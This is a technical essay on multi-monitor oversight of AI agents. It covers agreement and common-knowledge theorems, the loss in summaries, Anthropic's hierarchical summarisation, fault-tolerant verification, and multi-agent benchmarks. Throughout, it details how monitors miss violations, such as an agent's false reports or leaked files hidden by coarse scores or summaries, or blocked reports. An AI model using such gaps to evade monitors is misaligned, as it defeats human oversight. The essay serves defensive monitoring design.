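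A score also doesn't show whether two monitors are relying on the same evidence. The following example is adapted from the essay on the 1982 paper. Suppose half of all runs are bad, and there are two independent warning signs, each present in 90% of bad runs and 10% of ordinary ones. Each monitor sees one of the signs, chosen at random, and doesn't know which one the other sees. If both see a warning, both give a score of 90%. The probability that the run is bad is still 90% if they saw the same sign, but about 99% if they saw different ones. With only the scores, the monitors' best estimate is about 94%. If one monitor also named its sign, the other could tell whether they had seen the same one.

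### The cost of reaching agreement

Agreement is at least cheap, if the monitors share a prior. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), proves that two people who announce their estimates in turn need at most

1/(δε²) messages

before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, they need at most 1,000 messages, however long their logs are. Messages of two bits each are also enough, at the cost of a larger constant. The sender only has to indicate whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation and nothing else.

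The proof uses the average of the squared estimate over all possible runs. This average cannot fall as people learn more. As long as the two disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so disagreement this large must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

Aaronson contrasts this with the communication needed to find the right answer. For a randomly chosen function of two n-bit logs, the parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to n to get within even 1/10 of the true value with high probability. Agreement takes less communication because the estimate they agree on doesn't have to be accurate. Two monitors that both ignored their logs and estimated 1/2 would agree without exchanging any bits.

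The theorem also requires ideal reasoners. Aaronson describes how parties with limited computing power could imitate them, but this takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, which he considers impractical. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, by Lederman, lists assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state. For example, it must be common knowledge among the people which prior they share and that each updates it in the standard way. Two language models with different instructions do not obviously satisfy either condition. A company can partly make up for this by running its monitors on known cases and recording the scores they give for each kind of view.

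Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a shared prior. In this model, N agents, who may be people or AI systems, have to agree to within ε on M objectives. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method requires a number of bits of order

M · N² · log(1/ε).

The result concerns agreement about what AI systems should aim for, but it also applies to N monitors that have to agree on M questions about a run. With 20 monitors, ten questions and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, ignoring constants. That is little data for a network, but how fast the amount grows matters more. The number of bits doubles with twice as many questions and quadruples with twice as many monitors.

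The N² factor is the part of the formula that is less certain to hold for a team with a hub. The proof in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, adds up one exchange for every pair of agents, but one message to a hub can serve many pairs at once. The formula is therefore a better guide for monitors that communicate in pairs.

Nayebi's methods guarantee that agreement can be reached, but they require far more messages. One term in the number of messages is M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), where M is the number of questions, N is the number of monitors, and ε and δ are the tolerances. For one question and 20 monitors, with both tolerances at 0.1, this term exceeds ten trillion. Another term grows with the number of possible states, which is astronomical for long logs. Nayebi presents the methods as proof that agreement is possible, not as recommendations.

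### How far agreement can fall short

A company needs a good decision more than it needs monitors that agree. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measure the gap between agreement and a good decision in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. In their version of the exchange, parties with a shared prior repeatedly announce which decision currently looks best to them.

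Their main example is a larger version of the false-report case. Suppose each of two monitors sees a random number from 0 to 999, and the team has to name the last three digits of the sum. The reward for a correct answer is slightly higher if those digits are 000. Each monitor sees only its own number, so every answer looks equally likely to it, and both propose 000 for the extra reward. They would propose 000 whatever numbers they saw, so they learn nothing from each other's proposals and never change their answers. They are right once in a thousand runs, although sending both numbers would take only 20 bits. If each number were 0 or 1 instead, the sum would show whether the two match, as in the false-report case.

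Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that agreement cannot do much worse than this. If c bits of communication are enough for two parties to achieve an expected reward of α, and no reward is negative, then lasting agreement achieves at least

α · 2^(−c/2).

For c = 20 this is about a thousandth of α. In the false-report case, where c is 2 and α is 1, it is 1/2, the same as guessing. The guarantee weakens as the information is spread over more parties. With three monitors that each see a number from 0 to 999 and must name two such sums, agreement is right once in a million runs.

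"Lasting" means that no further exchange could change the decision, and reaching that point can take far longer than sending the logs. Suppose a report monitor sees which version of a document the agent cited, from 1 to 1,000, and a deed monitor sees which version it opened. The two numbers are equal or differ by one, and each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each neighbouring pair. A monitor that sees a number in the middle of the range puts the chance of a match at 43% and announces "different". Only a monitor that sees 1 or 1,000 puts it at 60% and announces "same". If both announce "different", that rules out only 1 and 1,000, so 2 and 999 become the new ends of the range. The exchange takes about 250 rounds on average. One bit from each monitor, showing whether its number is odd or even, would have been enough.

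Exchanging decisions works under some conditions. Collina and colleagues, whose work Bedaywi and colleagues discuss, call one of them weak learnability. It requires that whenever the best fixed decision is not good enough, at least one party can improve on it using only its own information. The confidential-file case meets this condition because a monitor that can confirm a run followed the rule always has useful information, but the false-report case does not, because neither monitor can do better than guess from its own log. A company can therefore check, for each rule, whether some monitor could improve on the best fixed decision using only its own log. If none can, the monitors should share facts from their logs instead of judgments about the run.

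### What a summary merges

A written summary can include such facts, and far more of them than a score can. Monitor i sends s_i(v_i(r)), where the function s_i produces the summary. If two trajectories lead to the same summary, nobody who reads only that summary can tell them apart. A summary is in effect a coarser view, so the three grades of misbehaviour apply to it unchanged. A violation that is detectable from the pooled logs may be undetectable from the pooled summaries.

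Accurate summaries can still make a trajectory with a violation look the same as one without. In the approval-count case, suppose the agent received 212 approvals but made 213 deployments. One monitor reports "about two hundred deployments approved" and the other reports "about two hundred deployments made". Neither summary contains anything suspicious, but together they no longer show that one deployment had no approval.

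If the company knows the rule, it can require both summaries to include the exact count. This follows Bedaywi and colleagues' suggestion that an AI agent's memory be judged by whether it supports good decisions later, not by how well it reconstructs the past. Their method sorts each party's possible observations into groups, and each party reports only which groups its observation belongs to. If some protocol works with c bits, however hard it is to find, their algorithm finds one that does almost as well. The number of bits this second protocol needs grows exponentially with c but does not depend on how many observations are possible. But the algorithm needs a complete list of possible observations and their joint probabilities. Nobody can write that list for an agent's logs, so the result can guide what monitors' summaries should preserve, but the algorithm can't be used to write them.

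### Why the summariser cannot know what to keep

A detail in one monitor's log often matters only because of something in another's. Suppose an agent serves 10,000 clients and may email a client only after opening that client's consent form. The file monitor logs which forms the agent opened, and the message monitor logs that it emailed client 4,417. Whether the run is allowed depends on the file monitor's entry for that client, but until the file monitor receives information about the email, it can't distinguish that entry from the other 9,999.

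If the file monitor has to write its summary first, the summary needs 10,000 bits to guarantee the right answer for whichever client turns out to matter. With fewer bits, two different sets of opened forms would share a summary. Those sets differ on at least one client, and a reader asked about that client would give the same answer for both sets and be wrong about one. A 300-token summary from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most about 5,000 bits, and ordinary prose carries much less.

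The hub can solve this problem with little communication by querying the file monitor about whether the agent opened the form for client 4,417. The client's number takes 14 bits and the answer takes one. The file monitor no longer has to predict which details will matter, because the hub has already used the other log to identify them.

For this to work, the file monitor's log must still exist, and the run may have to wait for the answer. The hub also needs a reason to ask. If the message monitor's summary mentions only "routine emails to several clients", the hub never gets the number 4,417 and can't tell which form to ask about. So at least one side has to report the relevant details in full, preferably the side with fewer of them. In the false-report case, neither side looks suspicious, so a hub that asks only when something seems wrong will never ask. It has to routinely check every claim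 in the report against the deed monitor's log.

Theory offers little guidance so far on how best to choose such questions. The parties in Bedaywi and colleagues' method do not adapt their messages to those they receive from each other, and the paper leaves open when adapting them would help.

### Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation

The monitoring system that Sumers and colleagues described in February 2025 combines summaries with a way to trace them to the original records. Classifiers that score one interaction at a time miss patterns such as click farms. They are also poor at finding harms that nobody has anticipated, because developers typically train them to detect particular ones. There was far too much unflagged traffic for people to read, and reading it would have raised privacy concerns.

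The system that Anthropic added works in three stages:

1. **Interaction summaries.** A language model reads one interaction, including everything the user sent and everything Claude produced. It writes a structured summary that covers the user's intent, any effects in the real world, and details such as the languages used. This reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens of text.
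2. **Usage summaries.** Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's context at once. A model reads them together, usually for a single user, and writes a report that breaks down the types of use and analyses potential harms. It cites representative interactions and assigns the usage to a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions.
3. **Human review.** The harm tier determines which reports go to people. A reviewer starts with the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

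The system still produces a score, but only after combining the summaries, so the model that assigns the harm tier can consider how the interactions relate. Anthropic also told the summariser to flag clearly harmful use that its instructions did not describe. This led the system to find attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions for computer use had not covered.

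Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team tested the interaction summaries by comparing them with the original records, from both real use and the company's own adversarial testing. They rated each summary's accuracy (whether it avoided inventing anything) and completeness (whether it captured everything important) as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model then in use, 96% scored "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

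These are good results for judging interactions one at a time. They are less informative about combining interactions, because a rater who compares one summary with one record can judge only what seems important in that record. The rater would probably accept the summary that omits client 4,417's consent form as complete. Errors also accumulate, so if 2% of summaries are incomplete, a usage summary based on 300 of them draws on about six incomplete ones. That hardly matters for a click farm, where hundreds of interactions show the same pattern, but it could matter a great deal if the evidence is in only one or two.

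Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that usage summaries are harder to check because they draw more abstract conclusions. They found the summaries to be "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice but give no figures. They also measured how well the harm tiers matched reviewers' judgements, and adjusted the instructions to improve the match. But reviewers started with the usage summary and read the original records only if the summary suggested a violation. If a summary left out a violation, reviewers would usually miss it too, so this procedure is better at revealing false alarms than missed harm.

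The citations let a reviewer check what the summary mentions, and the random sample can reveal what it omits. Suppose a user has 300 interactions and the reviewer reads 20 at random. If 30 of the 300 contain evidence of harm, the reviewer has almost a 90% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is about 7%.

Summaries did not remove the privacy problem either, since Anthropic applies the same access rules to them as to the original text. Sumers and colleagues reported that the company was extending the method to advanced cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where experts would use it to review usage patterns and refine their understanding of the threats. They were also working on automatic measures of summary quality. To capture the loss that matters for a team, such a measure would have to compare what a reader concludes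 from several summaries with what the same reader concludes from the full records.

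## When monitors must act together

A team needs less knowledge to detect misbehaviour than to act on it together. If a violation is distributed knowledge, one party, such as a hub, can learn of it by collecting what it needs from the monitors, and nobody else has to know. But if two monitors have to act at the same moment, each must be sure that the other will act too, and the other needs the same assurance before it acts. This requires common knowledge, which is much harder to get. The theorems about this cover networks of machines in general, including AI monitors that send each other messages.

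### Two monitors with one switch each

Suppose an agent transfers money between customers' accounts, and separate systems handle the debit and the credit. The debit monitor can suspend the agent's permission to debit accounts, and the credit monitor can suspend its permission to credit them. If only the debits stop, the agent keeps adding money to accounts without taking it from any other account, and if only the credits stop, customers lose money that never reaches the recipient. Suspending one permission is therefore worse than suspending neither, so each monitor will act only if it is certain that the other will too.

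This is the coordinated-attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978. In the version that Halpern and Moses analyse, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

Suppose the debit monitor detects something alarming and sends the message "suspend at noon", which arrives. The debit monitor doesn't know that it arrived. If the message was lost, the credit monitor will do nothing at noon, so the debit monitor cannot safely act yet. The credit monitor sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. The debit monitor now knows its message arrived, but the credit monitor doesn't know whether the acknowledgement did. If the acknowledgement was lost, the debit monitor will not act, so the credit monitor cannot safely act either. It needs an acknowledgement of its acknowledgement,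 and the debit monitor will be in the same position after sending that one.

No number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose some protocol worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which both monitors suspend. The sender of the last message acts without knowing whether it arrived, so it would also act if the message got lost. The protocol never lets one monitor act alone, so the other would then have to act without that message too. One message fewer would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The smallest number must then be zero, but the problem assumes that the monitors carry on as normal if they hear nothing.

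### Why acting together requires common knowledge

Halpern and Moses proved two more general results that explain this failure. The first is that whenever the monitors act under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are acting. Suppose both suspend in trajectory r. The debit monitor behaves the same way in any trajectory it cannot distinguish from r, so it suspends there too. Since the protocol is correct, the credit monitor also suspends there. The same argument applies to any trajectory that the credit monitor cannot distinguish from this one, and so on along every chain. Both monitors therefore suspend in every trajectory that a chain connects to r, which is what common knowledge means.

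The other result is that messages cannot create common knowledge if the network may fail to deliver them. Suppose five messages arrived, each in reply to the one before. The sender of the fifth cannot distinguish this trajectory from one in which only four arrived, and the sender of the fourth cannot distinguish that trajectory from one in which only three arrived. Five such steps lead to a trajectory in which no message arrived and neither monitor suspends, so it can never be common knowledge that both are suspending. Any protocol that never leaves one permission suspended without the other must therefore never suspend either.

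Each delivered message adds a level of knowledge. After the first, the credit monitor knows about the plan; after the second, the debit monitor knows that the credit monitor knows. A thousand messages give a thousand levels, which is still not enough. Common knowledge is defined by infinitely many levels, but *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that this is not why the monitors fail to reach it. If each monitor has only finitely many possible states, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite number of levels, and the monitors cannot reach that number either.

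Under this result, monitors can still coordinate using facts that would be common knowledge without any messages. If the monitors share a clock, it is common knowledge at noon that it is noon, so they could suspend both permissions at noon every day. But they can't use an unreliable network to arrange an extra suspension.

### Reliable delivery is not enough

Common knowledge can be impossible to achieve even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses prove that it is impossible if there is no limit on how long delivery takes. A small uncertainty about the delay also prevents it.

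Suppose every message takes between 0 and 50 milliseconds to arrive, and the debit monitor sends the credit monitor an alert without a timestamp. After 50 milliseconds, the debit monitor can be sure that the alert has arrived. But the credit monitor can't tell how long the alert took, so it must wait 50 milliseconds after receiving it to be sure that the debit monitor knows it arrived. Each further level of knowledge, such as the debit monitor knowing that the credit monitor knows this, takes another 50 milliseconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the alert never becomes common knowledge, even if the uncertainty in delivery time is only a nanosecond.

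If delivery always took exactly 50 milliseconds, the alert would be common knowledge after 50 milliseconds. The same is true if delivery times vary but the monitors share a clock and the alert states when the debit monitor sent it. Fagin and colleagues explain the difference by proving that a fact can become common knowledge only if everyone's knowledge changes at the same instant. Real clocks and networks are always somewhat imprecise, so strictly speaking, no new fact becomes common knowledge in a real system.

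This result seems too strong, since computers and people coordinate all the time. One explanation is that the imprecision often doesn't matter. If the company only requires both suspensions to fall within the same minute, a model that measures time in minutes may be accurate enough, and the monitors can have common knowledge in that model. Fagin and colleagues' test is whether the requirement also holds in the more detailed model. A requirement that the monitors act at exactly the same instant would fail this test.

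### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Another explanation is that most joint actions don't have to be perfectly simultaneous. Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge for these cases. Each replaces "everyone knows" in the definition with something easier to achieve, such as "everyone will know within 50 milliseconds of each other".

| Kind of common knowledge | What makes it possible | What the monitors can guarantee |
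|---|---|---|
| Full | A shared clock and delivery within a known time | Both suspend at the same moment |
| Within a margin | Delivery within a known time | Both suspend within that time of each other |
| Timestamped | Delivery before an agreed clock time | Each suspends when its own clock shows that time |
| Eventual | Delivery at some point, however late | If one suspends, the other does too, sooner or later |

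To act within a margin, the debit monitor can send the alert and suspend immediately, and the credit monitor can suspend when the alert arrives. If the agent makes ten transfers a second and the alert takes at most 200 milliseconds, about two transfers will be left half finished, and someone can probably repair those by hand. Eventual common knowledge is weaker and sets no limit on the delay. An hour's delay would leave 36,000 transfers half finished, so it suits actions where a long gap does little harm, such as closing two unused accounts.

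Timestamps can make the gap much smaller than the network delay. If the alert sets noon as the time to act and arrives before then, the gap depends only on how far apart the two clocks are. If the clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds, the monitors act within 10 milliseconds of each other, even if the alert took a minute to arrive. The drawback is that the agent keeps both permissions until noon.

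All these methods need the network to deliver the alert. Halpern and Moses prove that if the alert may never arrive, and hearing nothing means carrying on, no protocol can guarantee that if the first monitor acts, the second ever will. Resending the alert until it is acknowledged solves this only if the network is sure to recover eventually.

Another option is to require only a high probability that the monitors act together, which Halpern and Moses note is achievable under suitable assumptions about message delivery. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten copies of an alert is one in ten billion. But losses are often not independent, and an outage or an attacker who blocks the link would stop all ten.

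### Stopping by default

The impossibility results assume that a monitor that receives no messages carries on as before. A company can instead let the agent keep its permissions only while the monitors continue to receive messages from each other.

Halpern and Moses describe a protocol that shows how this helps, although they use it to make a logical point. Two machines with synchronised clocks each send the other an "OK" at every tick, as long as every earlier OK from the other has arrived on time. Suppose the clock ticks once a second and an OK gets lost. The receiver notices at the next tick and stops sending, so the other machine notices one tick later. If each monitor suspends its permission when an OK is missing, the suspensions are at most a second apart, however unreliable the network is. A monitor that detects a violation can trigger the same process by withholding its own OK, because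 the network can lose an OK but cannot create one.

The company loses the ability to keep the agent working through network faults. The two monitors send 172,800 messages a day between them, so if the network loses one in a million, lost messages will stop a harmless agent about every six days. Waiting for three missing OKs in a row would make these stops rare but would widen the gap between the suspensions. Anyone who can block the messages can also stop the agent at will. The default is safe only if stopping is safe, which is doubtful for an agent that runs a hospital's power supply, for example.

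### One hub with one switch

A simpler solution is to give a hub a switch that cuts off both permissions, for example by revoking a password that both depend on. Only one party then acts, so nobody needs common knowledge. The hub must control the switch directly, because if it sends separate orders to the two monitors, either order may get lost and the original problem returns.

The company then depends on the hub. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, list three drawbacks of a central monitor: communication bottlenecks, delays from distant components and a single point of failure. If the hub crashes, nobody can suspend anything. A second hub would help, but the two hubs would have to agree on which is in charge, which is again a coordination problem.

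A hub also depends on reports that may not arrive. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove a limit on what a hub can do when proof of a violation needs evidence from at least two sources and an adversary can block reports. In the confidential-file case, suppose the file monitor reports a confidential read but the hub receives nothing from the destination monitor. The agent may have sent nothing, or it may have sent the file outside and someone blocked the report. The hub has the same information in both cases, so if it must answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. It needs a third verdict, "unknown", and the company has to decide whether the agent may continue while that verdict stands.

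Kekatos and colleagues show how a hub can minimize "unknown" verdicts. Each monitor numbers its reports, so if report 7 arrives without report 6, the hub can detect that one is missing. Losing the latest report leaves no gap in the numbering, so each monitor also regularly sends the number of its latest report. This takes one short message per monitor per interval, however many events there are. If that message is missing too, the hub can only wait for a set time and then treat the monitor as unavailable. This scheme assumes that monitors report honestly.

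Kekatos and colleagues tested their design on a swarm of surveillance robots whose plans came from a language model. When they introduced faults such as missing evidence and silenced robots, a coordinator without these safeguards gave three false all-clears with no sign that anything was missing, while their design gave none.

### Actions that need not coincide

A company can sometimes redesign the response so that its steps are safe in any order, or in one particular order. In the transfer example, it could first stop the agent from starting new transfers, let those under way finish, and then suspend the two permissions. A delay between the suspensions would do no harm because no transfer would be in progress.

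This is slower, since the agent completes every transfer it has started, including any fraudulent ones. It also requires a safe intermediate state, which not every system has. Halpern and Moses mention databases that record the same transaction at several sites at slightly different times. The sites have inconsistent records during the "window of vulnerability" between those times. Most applications can tolerate a short window, but an agent that acts within milliseconds could take many actions during one.

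### Monitors that crash or answer late

So far the messages have been unreliable but the monitors have kept working. Monitors can also crash, and the others cannot tell a crashed monitor from a slow one. If monitors cannot wait for each other, each has to give a verdict based on whatever reports it has received, and their verdicts may differ.

Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, ask how many different verdicts such monitors need. In their model, each monitor writes what it saw into a shared memory, reads what is there, and eventually gives a verdict. A rule then turns the collection of verdicts into a decision, ignoring which monitor gave which. The decision must be right about what the participating monitors have collectively seen.

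One of their examples can be restated with agents that deploy software. Suppose all agents must deploy the same version, and at least one of them must have tested it. Each monitor sees which version one agent tested and which version that agent deployed.

| Monitor | Its agent tested | Its agent deployed | If only this monitor takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 0 | Version 1 | Forbidden |
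| 2 | Version 1 | Version 1 | Allowed |
| 3 | Version 0 | Version 2 | Forbidden |

Two verdicts, red and green, are not enough here. Slides by Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and colleagues (2016), *Algorithms and Lower Bounds for the Number of Opinions in Wait-free RV*, give a short argument. A monitor running alone must output a verdict that leads to the right decision, so monitors 1 and 3 output red when alone and monitor 2 outputs green.

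When monitors 1 and 2 both take part, monitor 1 outputs red if it finishes before monitor 2 starts, as it would alone. If monitor 2 finishes first, it outputs green. Small changes in timing lead from the first case to the second, and each changes what only one monitor observes. Somewhere along the way, one monitor must output red and the other green. Agents 1 and 2 together followed the rules, so this mixture has to mean "allowed". The same argument produces a mixture for monitors 2 and 3, but their agents deployed different versions, so it has to mean "forbidden". No combination rule can give the mixture both meanings.

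Adding a third verdict, orange, solves the problem. A monitor reports red if it finds two different deployed versions, orange if it finds one version that nobody has tested, and green if it finds one version that somebody has tested. The run is forbidden if any monitor reports red or none reports green. This works because the last monitor to write its observation then reads all the observations.

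The number of verdicts needed depends on how often new observations can reverse the right answer. In this example, adding monitors 1, 2 and 3 in turn makes the answer forbidden, then allowed, then forbidden again. Fraigniaud and colleagues call the length of the longest such alternating sequence the alternation number. They prove that for every k up to the number of monitors, some rule with alternation number k needs at least k verdicts, and that k + 1 verdicts are enough for any such rule. Each monitor can add at most one reversal, so 20 monitors never need more than 21 verdicts, which fit in five bits. The earlier approval-count case needed unlimited levels because its monitors could not read each other's observations.

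Giving each monitor a certificate, a small piece of supporting evidence, can further reduce the number of verdicts needed. *Minimizing the Number of Opinions for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Decision Using Well-Quasi Orderings* proves that three verdicts are then enough for every rule. Every allowed run has some set of certificates that makes the monitors accept it. No set makes them accept a forbidden run, so the agent could in principle supply the certificates itself.

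These results are about reaching a correct decision from the verdicts, but somebody still has to collect the verdicts and act on them. Bonakdarpour and colleagues noted that researchers had not studied how the verdicts should feed back into the system. The simplest approach they mention is to send every verdict to a human or machine control centre, which brings back the dependence on a hub.

### How much sharing produces common knowledge

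If delivery is reliable enough to treat sharing as a joint event, the monitors may not all need to share with each other. *Learning What Others Know* shows that sharing only within subgroups makes a fact common knowledge in the whole team exactly when the fact was common distributed knowledge beforehand. This means that each subgroup had distributed knowledge of the fact, each had distributed knowledge that every other subgroup did, and so on without end.

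The confidential-file case shows why the choice of subgroups matters. Suppose two offices each have a file monitor and a destination monitor. Both file monitors see the same file log, and both destination monitors see the same network log. If the agent sends a confidential file outside and each office's two monitors share their views, both offices learn of the violation. Each office also knows that the other has learned of it, because it knows that the other's monitors saw the same logs. The violation becomes common knowledge among all four monitors without any messages between the offices. If the file monitors share only with each other, and the destination monitors do the same, no monitor learns anything new.

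Both offices can discover the violation and still be unable to safely carry out a response that requires both to act. Suppose the second office's destination monitor is sometimes switched off, and the first office can't tell when. On a day when the monitor is on, both offices learn that the agent broke the rule, but the first doesn't know that the second knows, so it can't safely rely on the second to act.

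The condition also assumes that everyone knows who shares with whom, that everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Monitors can't establish this over an unreliable network during a run, but a company can build it in beforehand, for example by giving the monitors standing access to each other's logs and saying so in every monitor's instructions. If one monitor secretly reads another's log, it gets the same information, but the second monitor doesn't know this and so can't rely on the first to act.

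## Tests of language models that have to combine partial information

If a violation is distributed knowledge, an ideal reasoner with all the monitors' views would always detect it. Language models are not ideal reasoners, so only experiments can show whether they draw the conclusions that pooled views allow. Many of the relevant experiments had groups of models make an ordinary decision rather than monitor an agent. Others varied how much of an agent's run a single monitor read.

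### Hidden profiles in groups of people and models

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task. All the members of a group share some facts, and each also has facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the members combine what they know individually. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups given this task discussed substantially more shared than unique information. These groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

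Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to language models. In one task, four agents choose between three places to go in an emergency, one of which lies across a bridge. One agent knows that the river is almost as high as the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

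Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% with only their own facts and no discussion. The researchers did not tell the agents that others in their group had different information. Across 15 models, mostly from 2025, groups chose correctly after discussion 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with full information. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

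Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves and also tested people on those. Human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, and people who had all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%, so the model was better than people at using complete information but worse at assembling it.

Longer discussions and larger groups did not reliably help. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks rose from 10.8% after five rounds of discussion to 23.3% after fifteen, but fell to 13.3% after twenty. On a wider set of tasks, discussion improved its accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

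### Failing to share and failing to reason

A group can fail because nobody mentions the decisive fact or because nobody draws the right conclusion from it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarising it every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
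| Two rounds of giving facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts posted in full at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always chose correctly when given all the facts, so the main failure was in sharing information. The 18 tasks were unusually hard for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored 55% on the complete benchmark after ordinary discussion, so its gains may be larger here than on other tasks.

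Telling the agents to share everything was much less effective than posting the facts for them, and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three hand-written tasks only to 46.7%. A company that wants monitors to pool certain details should therefore have software send those details automatically rather than rely on each monitor to bring them up. But a HiddenBench task has only about a dozen short facts. An agent's log can have thousands of entries, and posting them all brings back the problem of length.

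Sharing information is also not always enough for a group to decide well. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks. It cites a 2025 experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which a language model facilitated groups of people. The groups shared more information but did not make better decisions.

### Controlling who speaks next

Babu and colleagues' method, also called Consilience, improves discussion by deciding at each turn what kind of message the group needs and which agent should write it. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The system combines these reports with measures of whether recent messages repeated known facts or added new evidence, and whether the group became confident too early. It then chooses one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, give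 a new fact, or let a quiet agent contribute. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has written the fewest messages, because it is most likely to have facts the others lack. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's.

Babu and colleagues tested Consilience in August 2026 on HiddenBench tasks with 12 open-weight models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. The best version of the method averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 26% when the agents took turns. For 11 of the 12 models, some version of the method matched or beat agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy was 43.1% for groups that took turns, 95.4% for agents with all the facts, and 100% for groups using Consilience.

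Language models can do better with discussion than with all the facts at once, because they sometimes overlook or confuse facts that arrive together, and a discussion presents them gradually. An ideal reasoner could not do better this way. The comparison may not be exact, however, because Consilience's accuracies are all multiples of 1/45, to within rounding, while the baselines' accuracies fit a set of 65 tasks, which suggests that the two did not cover the same tasks. The method also takes a lot of computation, since before each message it tries every available request in a separate copy of the discussion.

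Removing the rule that asks quiet agents to contribute reduced accuracy the most. A hub for monitors could easily adopt this rule by regularly querying the monitors that have reported least.

### Results on models of late 2026

Newer models are much better at pooling a few facts if they can explain their reasoning. In October 2026, Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested three models from the GPT-5.6 family and three from Claude 5.5. These are much newer than the models in HiddenBench, though not the latest. Four agents estimated how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. All four knew the usual workload, and each had one private fact about the coming week. Unlike the agents in HiddenBench, they knew that every member had a fact of its own. After ten rounds, the median of their estimates became the group's decision, which counted as accurate if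 it was within one worker of the right answer for every role.

| What the agents sent each other | Accurate decisions in 240 runs |
|---|---|
| Estimates with explanations | 221 |
| Estimates alone | 8 |
| Estimates with a fixed sentence that contained no facts | 1 |

For some roles, all the private facts changed demand in the same direction. The right answer then lay outside the range of the first estimates, so no compromise between them could be correct. The agents had to add up the changes, which required knowing the facts behind the estimates.

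In principle, an agent could have worked out much of this information from the estimates alone, by comparing a colleague's first estimate with the usual workload and inferring the colleague's private fact. Ideal reasoners can often recover each other's evidence from exact numbers in this way, but these models almost never managed it. This is direct evidence against having monitors share only suspicion scores, although the task was about staffing and the models ran at a low reasoning setting.

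*What Must LLM Agents Communicate* (2026) notes that its rule for pooling probabilities works only if each agent reports the exact probability implied by its evidence. According to work cited in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, language models in opinion simulations sometimes fail even a weaker requirement, that the probabilities they give a claim and its negation add up to one.

In Gao's harder task, six agents had to reconcile their facts as well as add them up. Two facts described the same contract in different units, and another two described a new contract and its cancellation. With explanations, the group's decision was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but the agents' own estimates also agreed to within one worker in only 92 of those. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 met this stricter standard in 78 of 80 runs, and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 10 of 120. If a hub takes the median,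 only the decision has to be right, so the lower figure matters mainly where monitors have to act on their own estimates.

When the agents sent only numbers in this task, they agreed on a wrong answer in 37 runs and on a right one in only one, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy.

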